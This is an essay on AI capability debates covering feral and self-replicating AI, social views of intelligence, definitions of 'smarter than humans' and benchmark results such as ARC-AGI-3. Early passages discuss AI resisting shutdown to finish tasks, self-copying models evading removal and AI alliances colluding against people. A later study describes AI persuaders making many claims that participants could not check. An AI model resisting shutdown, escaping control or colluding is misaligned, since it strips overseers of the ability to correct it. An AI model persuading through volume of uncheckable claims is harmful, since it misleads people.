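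Boudry is right that intelligence does not automatically bring a wish to dominate, but chess programs are poor evidence about what an AI agent would do if it had that wish. A chess program can only choose moves, so it could not cause trouble however clever it became. An agent that can send emails and run code has many more opportunities to cause trouble.

Another argument for expecting AI to resist shutdown does not involve selection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. If Russell is right, developers could select carefully for obedience and still get a system that avoided shutdown whenever doing so helped with its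 task.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that many AI models are free for anyone to copy and modify, so no single breeder is in charge. Some users may select for content that keeps people hooked, or for the ability to attack computer systems. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that harmful AI would still reflect human aims, as addictive cigarettes do. He is probably right that this is breeding, but the results could still harm people.

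All of them agree that AI would be far more dangerous if it reproduced without human control, or "went feral". In a simulation called Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasitic programs soon evolved. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some AI research is moving towards this. Their examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry notes that people still choose the coding tests that decide which versions survive.

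The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models' success on component skills of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but these were controlled tests, which do not show that a model could copy itself and survive in the outside world. If a model did, attempts to remove it might favour the copies that were hardest to find, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to find and remove feral AI. That depends on the defenders' AI being at least nearly as capable as the feral AI and as obedient as the defenders think it is.

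### Intelligence as a social achievement

Good imagined an intelligence explosion that began with one machine designing a better one. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think this picture is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, and they describe four steps:

- Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger social groups.
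- Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, so that nobody had to rediscover it all.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate people over longer periods than anyone's working life.
- AI models learn from this accumulated record and can now work with people and with each other.

A Sumerian scribe could record deliveries of grain without understanding the economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from shifting groups of people and AI agents, in which an agent with a difficult problem might create several copies of itself, give each a different part and combine the results.

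*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why society might matter so much. An AI model that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. It would have needed new data. A program that learns alone in a simple world tends to find something that works, repeat it and stop learning. Other learners keep changing the problem, so there is more to learn. Faster cheetahs make gazelles evolve to run faster, which favours still faster cheetahs. Game-playing programs have improved in a similar way by playing against themselves.

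Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues discuss competition, social relationships and major evolutionary transitions as sources of new data. They admit that each has had only partial success in AI. They hope a combination will work better, but this is still a proposal. They also note that individuals often become simpler when they become parts of a larger whole. Some social insects, for example, have castes with smaller brains. A highly integrated society of people and AI might therefore discover less than a loose one. They say human culture has avoided this so far because people can move freely between overlapping groups.

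The historical sequence is plausible, but it depends on a loose definition of intelligence. The first step concerns how brains evolved, and the third concerns record-keeping by people whose brains had hardly changed. Both count as increases in intelligence only if the definition covers brains and grain ledgers alike, and a definition that broad could also include markets or the postal service.

### Reasoning models that argue with themselves

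Evans and colleagues also have evidence from a study of AI models that two of them co-wrote. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and several ordinary ones, then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in their written working. The reasoning models' working was much more likely to include self-questioning and other points of view, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the answers. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly challenged its own assumptions, while an ordinary model from the same company went straight to a wrong answer.

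To test whether this style of reasoning helped, Kim and colleagues altered the activity inside a small model based on DeepSeek-R1. They had found a pattern of activity that often accompanied expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

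They also trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. As its accuracy climbed from near zero to about 58%, it began to question and contradict itself more often. In another test, some models first studied solutions written as dialogue, while others studied solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. With one type of model, the dialogue group reached 40% accuracy and the other group about 18%. With another type, the dialogue group mainly had a faster start.

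These results are good evidence that an argumentative style helps small models with this kind of puzzle, but much weaker evidence about societies. The altered model also checked its answers more often, which accounts for part of the improvement. And the voices all came from one model, with the same training and no private information or interests, so their disagreement doesn't show that the model is a group of separate individuals.

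Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the models simulate a group or a single mind that argues with itself. Evans and colleagues go further, describing a reasoning model's internal process as a "community conversation" and saying that, in a very real sense, the intelligence explosion is already here. They could reply that the difference between a group and a mind arguing with itself hardly matters, because some psychologists think human reasoning began as conversation that people learned to carry on in their heads. But if every mind that questions itself counts as a society, the experiments cannot show that societies do better than individuals.

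A direct test would compare one model with a group of AI agents that had the same total computing power but different information and tasks. It would also need to run long enough to show whether the group kept making discoveries that built on one another, as human cultures do, which solving arithmetic puzzles does not test.

Hendrycks also expects many AI systems rather than one, but he fears that competition between them will displace people. Evans and colleagues rely on institutions, with AI systems in different branches of government checking each other and the AI systems of private companies. Hendrycks proposes something similar, an alliance of AI systems that would restrain any member that tried to seize power, but he warns that its members might collude against people. Evans and colleagues say that a courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever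 fills them. But it also works because different people fill those roles. If copies of one model filled all three, they would probably make the same mistakes.

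## What it could mean to be smarter than humans

Sutton's argument that the most intelligent things will end up with the power assumes that somebody can tell which things are the most intelligent. As in Smith's essay, the answer depends on which people and tasks the comparison covers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, raises the same problem with the term "human-level AI".

### Four choices

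Suppose somebody claims that a program is better than people at translating Polish contracts into English. Nobody can check this without first settling four things:

- *Which people.* Most adults know no Polish, so almost any program beats the median adult. A professional translator is a tougher opponent, and the best legal translator alive is tougher still. Humanity as a whole is the toughest, since it could put a team of translators and lawyers on the job.
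- *Which tasks.* A program may handle a standard lease well and get lost in a shareholder agreement full of cross-references.
- *Which resources.* A translator with ten minutes and no dictionary might lose to a program that the same translator would beat with a week and a law library. Cost matters too, if the program's advantage comes from running it a thousand times and picking the best version.
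- *How to combine the scores.* If the program makes fewer grammatical mistakes but more mistakes about who owes money to whom, the verdict depends on how much each kind of mistake counts.

Whether AI counts as smarter than people can depend on which people it is compared with. In a 2024 post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had already reached superhuman performance in some surprisingly complex jobs, if "superhuman" means better than most humans. In the same passage, he said that no AI did every task, or even most tasks, better than a human.

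The ranking of two agents can also depend on how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine two agents that earn points in rounds. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round and sticks to it. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 points a round, and then earns a full point every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 points to 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and leads from then on.

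### Dominance and weights

An AI system *dominates* people if it is at least as good as they are on every task and better on at least one. In that case, there is no need to argue about how to combine the scores. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

Suppose an AI system is scored on four abilities, with the scores set so that people get 100 on each. The AI system gets 180, 150, 60 and 40. If all four abilities count equally, its average is (180 + 150 + 60 + 40) / 4, or 107.5, which is higher than people's. If the last two abilities count double, its average is (180 + 150 + 2 × 60 + 2 × 40) / 6, or 88.3, which is lower. Its average falls below people's once the last two abilities count more than 1.3 times as much as the others.

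Other ways of combining the same scores give different answers. The geometric mean in the table is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so low scores lower it more than they would an ordinary average.

| How to combine the scores | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 100 | 107.5 |
| Average, last two abilities count double | 100 | 88.3 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 89.7 |
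| Average, with no credit above 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Lowest score only | 100 | 40 |

All of these methods are reasonable. Someone hiring a bookkeeper, for example, has good reason to weigh the same abilities differently from someone choosing an expedition leader.

The average also depends on the units. A score of 180 might mean that the system solved 80% more problems, or that it finished in a little over half the time. A researcher who preferred a scale on which that result came to 120 would get an equal-weight average of 92.5, and people would be ahead again without any change in the AI. Dominance doesn't depend on the units in this way. If the system raised its two weak scores to 100, it would dominate people on any scale that kept each test's results in the same order, and no choice of weights could put people ahead.

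The drawback is that dominance is very rare. A Nobel laureate in physics does not dominate a twelve-year-old who knows more song lyrics. Anyone who wants to deny that AI is smarter than people can also keep adding tasks until they find one that AI does badly, however trivial. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids these problems by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest.

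The weaker claim that AI is ahead in *most* respects doesn't explicitly weight them, but it still depends on what counts as one respect. An AI that is better at mathematics gets one win if mathematics is a single item on the list, and three if algebra, geometry and calculus are separate items.

### A calculator, a chimpanzee and a company

A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls it "a genius in math" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, but few people would say it is smarter than they are. People seem to expect ability at a range of tasks before they call something smarter, although they rarely say how wide that range must be.

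Researchers at Kyoto University briefly showed numerals at random places on a screen, covered them, and had chimpanzees and university students touch the places in numerical order. When the numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu did better than the students. Other researchers later found that people could reach similar accuracy with enough practice. So whether Ayumu had the better working memory for this task depended partly on a resource, the amount of training people got. Even if his advantage had held up, few people would have called him smarter than the students, because memory for briefly seen numerals is a small part of most people's idea of intelligence.

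A company comes much closer to being smarter than a person. Companies design airliners, which no individual could do alone. A company can also give each problem to whichever employee is best at it, so with enough time it should do at least as well as any of its employees on nearly every intellectual task. In practice it often does worse, because managers ignore the employee who knows the answer. It also does badly when time is short, since a large firm may need a week to answer a question that a person can answer in a second.

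Most people would hesitate to call a company smarter than a human being, perhaps because its cleverness belongs to humans. How we judge companies matters for AI because developers can run thousands of copies of one model together. If it is fair to compare one copy with one person, it may be fair to compare ten thousand copies with a large company. *Keep the Future Human* goes further and describes superintelligent systems that could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

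### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, looked for what the definitions of intelligence that psychologists and AI researchers use have in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything an agent can act in and get results from, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

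Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent. It can be a program, an animal or a person, and all that matters is which action it chooses after what it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward. The goal is to collect reward, so an environment can represent any goal by rewarding progress towards it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
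- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π) is the agent's total score, its "universal intelligence".

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think a clever agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on intelligence tests, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

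The formula measures the ability to do well in many environments, which the calculator lacks. Legg and Hutter observe that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. Deep Blue does badly in nearly every environment except standard chess.

On this definition, an AI system is smarter than a person if its total is higher, even if the person does better in some environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30, so a system could fall behind people in many complicated situations, such as running a hospital, and make up for it in simple ones.

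Nobody can calculate the totals, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights also depend on the choice of computer, because a program's length varies with the machine that runs it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice can make almost the whole score come from any single environment. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for instance to the simplest possible machine. That would prevent the worst abuses, but it would still be a choice about how to weight the environments.

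### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at a fixed task is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can make a system good at almost any such task with enough data or built-in knowledge, much as a student can get full marks in an exam by memorising the answers without understanding the subject. His measure accounts for the system's *priors* (what it knows before it starts), its *experience* (how much practice or data it gets) and the *generalisation difficulty* of the tasks (roughly, how far they differ from what it has met before).

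If two people start with the same knowledge of an unfamiliar card game, and after 20 games one wins regularly while the other is still losing, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least at card games. A program that needed ten million practice games before it could beat them both would be the most skilled of the three, but quite possibly the least intelligent.

An AI system would be smarter than people in this sense if it started with similar knowledge and needed less experience than they do to learn a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this. A fair starting point is hard to define because a language model has read far more than any person could in a lifetime, while a newborn baby has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. There is no agreed way to compare these two advantages.

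Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes an adult would avoid. Psychologists often separate "fluid" intelligence, the general ability to deal with new problems, from "crystallised" intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Chollet is mostly interested in the fluid kind.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That seems right. Chollet's measure suits a scientist comparing AI with the human mind, but for anyone worried about jobs or security, what a system can do matters more than how efficiently it learned to do it. A system that can break into a bank's computers is a threat even if it needed a million lifetimes of text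 to learn how.

### Levels of performance

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that ranks AI systems by how many people they outperform. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale with examples of *narrow* systems, which work in only one area.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
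| **2: Competent** | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | |
| **3: Expert** | At least the 90th percentile | |
| **4: Virtuoso** | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at the board game Go |
| **5: Superhuman** | Better than every human | Stockfish at chess, AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins |

Level 0 is for software without AI, and level 1, "Emerging", is for systems about as good as an unskilled person. A *general* system has to meet a level's standard across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places AI systems of about 2024 at only the Emerging level of general ability.

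The words "skilled adults" make the scale stricter than it may appear. A system that translates Polish is compared only with people who can translate Polish, so it could beat 95% of all adults and still fall short of Competent. Excellent results on some tasks also can't make up for poor results on others. A system that beat every human at half of all tasks but only a third of skilled adults at the rest would not be Competent overall, because a system must reach that level on most tasks.

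A general system at level 5 would come very close to dominating the best person at each task, but the scale requires this only for most tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think it is too crude to call every system either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five degrees of generality based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered.

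### The ten-part AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that people could lose control of superhuman AI, and Gary Marcus, who thinks the technology is still far from justifying such fears.

They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests correlate. The theory underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each of ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and an AI system with the full 100 would count as AGI. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

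| Ability | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | Knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | Understanding a passage and writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| **On-the-spot reasoning** | Working out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
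| **Working memory** | Keeping a short list in mind and updating it | 2 | 4 |
| **Storing long-term memories** | Remembering a story or a user's preferences later | 0 | 0 |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| **Visual processing** | Noticing what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| **Auditory processing** | Writing down speech, following a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
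| **Speed** | Reacting quickly to a sound or an image | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but neither model got any points for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They warn that a system could score a total of 90 and still have this serious disability, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also say equal weights are only one reasonable option.

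The scoring also caps each ability at ten points, so a system that outperformed every mathematician would get the same credit as one that knew the mathematics expected of an educated adult. The score therefore measures how close a system is to human level, but gives little information about how far the system has gone beyond it. The second-to-last row of the earlier table shows how such a limit lowers an uneven system's average from 107.5 to 75. So GPT-5 could score 57 and still be much better than most people at some things, as Hendrycks and colleagues say current systems are.

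Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores at all, because addition lets strengths make up for weaknesses, while in a person or an engine one broken part can hold back everything else. He recalculated the results with several kinds of average. GPT-5 gets 58% with the ordinary average (he cites the original score as 58, while the table has 57), 16% with the geometric mean, and 0% with the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. His preferred measure averages over the whole range from lenient to harsh and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

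Fourati is right that a total can hide a crippling weakness, but the 16% depends heavily on how close to zero GPT-5's memory score is assumed to be. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaced the model's zero for memory with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given a result of about 39%.

Whether an AI counts as smarter than people also depends on which tools it may use. Developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it its old notes to reread or letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that create a brittle illusion of general ability. They have a point, since rereading everything takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a job lasts for weeks. But people with bad memories keep diaries, and an employer may not care whether an employee remembered an appointment or looked it up.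 It makes sense to exclude these tools when testing the model's own abilities, but to allow them when testing how well it does a job.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this kind of definition for being precise about whom it compares AI with, but finds it unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, which have to notice for themselves when a task needs doing.

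### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is closer to what investors and workers want to know. It also requires autonomy, so a very capable system that needed constant supervision would not qualify.

The definition is less clear about what "most" means. It could refer to tasks, working hours or wages. Counting wages would give an hour of surgery more weight than an hour of cleaning, and unpaid work such as raising one's own children might not count at all. The definition also doesn't mention cost. A business may replace an employee with a system that does the job slightly worse for a hundredth of the price, which wouldn't be evidence that the system was smarter. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks both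 more effectively and more cheaply than people.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used an even simpler economic test: whether an AI system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. Profit depends on competition, prices and patents, so the same system could pass the test in one market and fail it in another.

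Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar give one of the most demanding definitions, which appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that can perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", which is even stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

The table sets out what an AI system would have to do under each of the main definitions.

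| Definition | Compared with | How results combine | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legg and Hutter** | Any other agent | Weighted sum in which simple environments count most | A higher total than people |
| **Chollet** | People with similar starting knowledge | Skill gained, allowing for experience and difficulty | Learning new tasks more efficiently than people |
| **Morris and colleagues** | Skilled adults | Same standard on most tasks | For level 5, beating everyone at most tasks |
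| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | A well-educated adult | Sum of ten scores with a limit on each | All 100 points, which means matching the adult |
| **OpenAI** | People who do the work | A majority of valuable work, by some unstated count | Doing that work better, with little supervision |

A system could meet one of these definitions and none of the others. An AI that took over most office work after training on enormous amounts of data might meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. One that learned as quickly as a bright child, but had only just started learning, would meet Chollet's but not OpenAI's.

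### Kelly's objection that there is no single scale

Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea because intelligence has many dimensions. He thinks the picture of a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI about to climb past them, repeats an old error about evolution, which placed fish, reptiles and mammals on successive rungs. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns for years, which no person could do.

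Kelly is right that there is no agreed single scale for intelligence, and the four-ability example shows the problem with assuming one. But a comparison can make sense without a single scale. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is better under any scoring system, even though the events are measured in different units. One who wins eight is still ahead in most events, however the points are awarded. AI could similarly overtake people in most mental tasks, and Kelly agrees that AI systems will "exceed us in many dimensions".

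He denies that any one system will do everything better. He argues from an engineering rule that a designer cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. This may well be true, but the relevant comparison is with people, who are generalists too. A general AI system could lose to Stockfish at chess and still beat every human player. It could also run Stockfish when it needed a chess move, just as people use calculators.

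Kelly also supplies a counterexample to his own argument. His list of possible minds begins with one just like a human mind, only faster, which he considers the easiest to imagine. Such a mind could do anything that the human could, in less time. It would dominate its human original, and "smarter" would be a fair word for it, or at least a much clearer one than "different". (Psychologists also find that people's results on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so many dimensions and a general ability can coexist.)

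So the objection works against the unqualified claim that AI is smarter than people. It barely weakens the claim that AI exceeds people in many respects, as long as whoever makes it is willing to list them.

### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) describes asking Bengio at a conference why he called AI superhuman when it lacked self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. He meant AI that would outperform people at a vast array of tasks. Vallor objects that this treats a human being as nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks.

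She takes "superhuman" to mean human to a greater degree. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, besides being strong. Nobody calls a forklift superhuman for being strong, or a cheetah for being fast. She argues that calling AI superhuman teaches people to judge themselves by their output, which industrial employers have encouraged for centuries. She sees the same habit in schools that train children to produce the expected answers to test questions.

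*How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* raises a similar worry, that people are redefining intelligence as whatever AI can do. It points out that university admission tests are used to compare AI with humans even as institutions are abandoning some of those tests as poor measures of human ability.

Vallor's argument about the word "superhuman" is not very strong, because people say that a chess program plays at a superhuman level without meaning that it has feelings. She is also more certain than the evidence allows that AI systems have no experiences at all. But her overall argument doesn't depend on that certainty, because even a conscious AI could be a poor guide to what matters in a human life.

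She is more convincing about what a list of tasks leaves out. Suppose a friend who is hopeless at conversation visits someone in hospital. A chatbot might score higher on every measure of comforting talk, but the patient could still prefer the friend because the friend chose to come. A benchmark could show that the chatbot talks better, but it would be the wrong way to judge which visitor was worth more.

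Vallor still shares Bengio's concern about putting powerful, unreliable systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons, but says he could make the case without the word "superhuman". An AI system that can break into a power station's computers better than any person endangers the people who depend on the station, whether or not the system has anything like a human inner life.

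## Where AI systems beat people on tests and where they do not

Headlines about AI test results tend to leave out the details that the claim about Polish contracts depended on, such as who the people were and how long they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. The results below vary widely in how well they meet that standard.

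### Competitions

Smith's evidence that AI is overtaking people included gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contestants are school students, who get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, and about one in twelve receives gold. A system that earns gold has done better than most of the world's strongest young mathematicians, though not necessarily all of them. The medal is weak evidence about how AI compares with professional mathematicians, who may spend years on one problem.

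At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three university students had five hours and one shared computer to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 within the same time limit. However, a company can run many copies of a model at once and submit the most promising answer, which three students sharing a computer cannot do. Contest problems also come with a precise statement and an automatic check, and few programming jobs offer either.

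### Persuading strangers by text

Persuasion has no correct answers to score, so researchers measure how far people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader. Most of the team work at Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute.

In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

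| Persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary online workers** | 132 | 4.7 points |
| **Professional canvassers** | 19 | 6.9 points |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 87 | 7.2 points |
| **Elite debaters** | 56 | 8.3 points |
| **Returning debaters, after coaching** | 43 | 9.7 points |
| **AI** | Several models | 13.9 points |

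The debaters, who included four world champions, had strong incentives to try hard. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching that followed, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

The debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

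The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Among both humans and AI models, the groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

The AI's advantage thus seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Whether that makes it the better persuader depends on the purpose of the comparison. The unrestricted result matters more to a political campaign, which has no reason to slow its chatbot down, while the tie is more relevant to whether AI argues better than a champion debater, word for word. The rules also slowed the humans somewhat, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

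Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

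This result counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because nobody in the experiment could lose more than a pound. Canvassers may also be unable to use many of their in-person skills when typing to strangers.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of Chollet's test of how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

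One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players have to work that out, and how to win, by trying things. Each game has several levels, the first of which is easy, and later ones combine everything learned so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, movement and agents with goals.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games describes what people can do as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a typical tester could have failed plenty of them without changing the 100% figure.

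The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The AI system's score for the level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, it gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an AI system can't make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others.

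The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it is harder to match than the typical tester's performance. But testers earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, regardless of how many moves they used, so they had less reason to save moves than an AI system whose score depends on it. The AI also has no limit on how much it can reason between moves, while testers had to stop after 30 minutes.

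### Two scores for the same model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private games.

The difference was in what the model could remember. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it wrote to itself, but it lost the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness kept that hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations so that Astra could keep using them. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

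OpenAI had argued since July that memory problems were lowering models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with two settings enabled, one that retained its reasoning and one that condensed its conversations.

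The 62.7% score compares Astra with models from other companies, because ARC Prize gives them all the same simple interface. Astra's 99.9% score measures what it can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

The second score is also better for comparing Astra with people, because human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Under the Standard harness, Astra is more like a person who gets amnesia after every move but can read her own notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under those conditions. That is reasonable, but the human testers did not have to play that way.

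With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, Astra learns these games more efficiently than people.

It is much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 games in the foundation's original semi-private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

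Many news reports compared scores from two different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW says it published this comparison too. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* raises the objection that rival developers cannot use the proprietary software behind Astra's top score. This matters for ranking companies, but much less for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize itself has a more important reservation, that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. It does not claim that Astra is AGI.

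### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Models can overtake the average person on a benchmark once developers know it well, as they have on earlier ARC puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People who tried the puzzles averaged about 60%, and the leading models now score higher.

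But these models may have had a lot of practice. AI systems receive the grids as numbers, and when the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its working. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the testers hadn't mentioned the colours or the name of the benchmark. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material during training.

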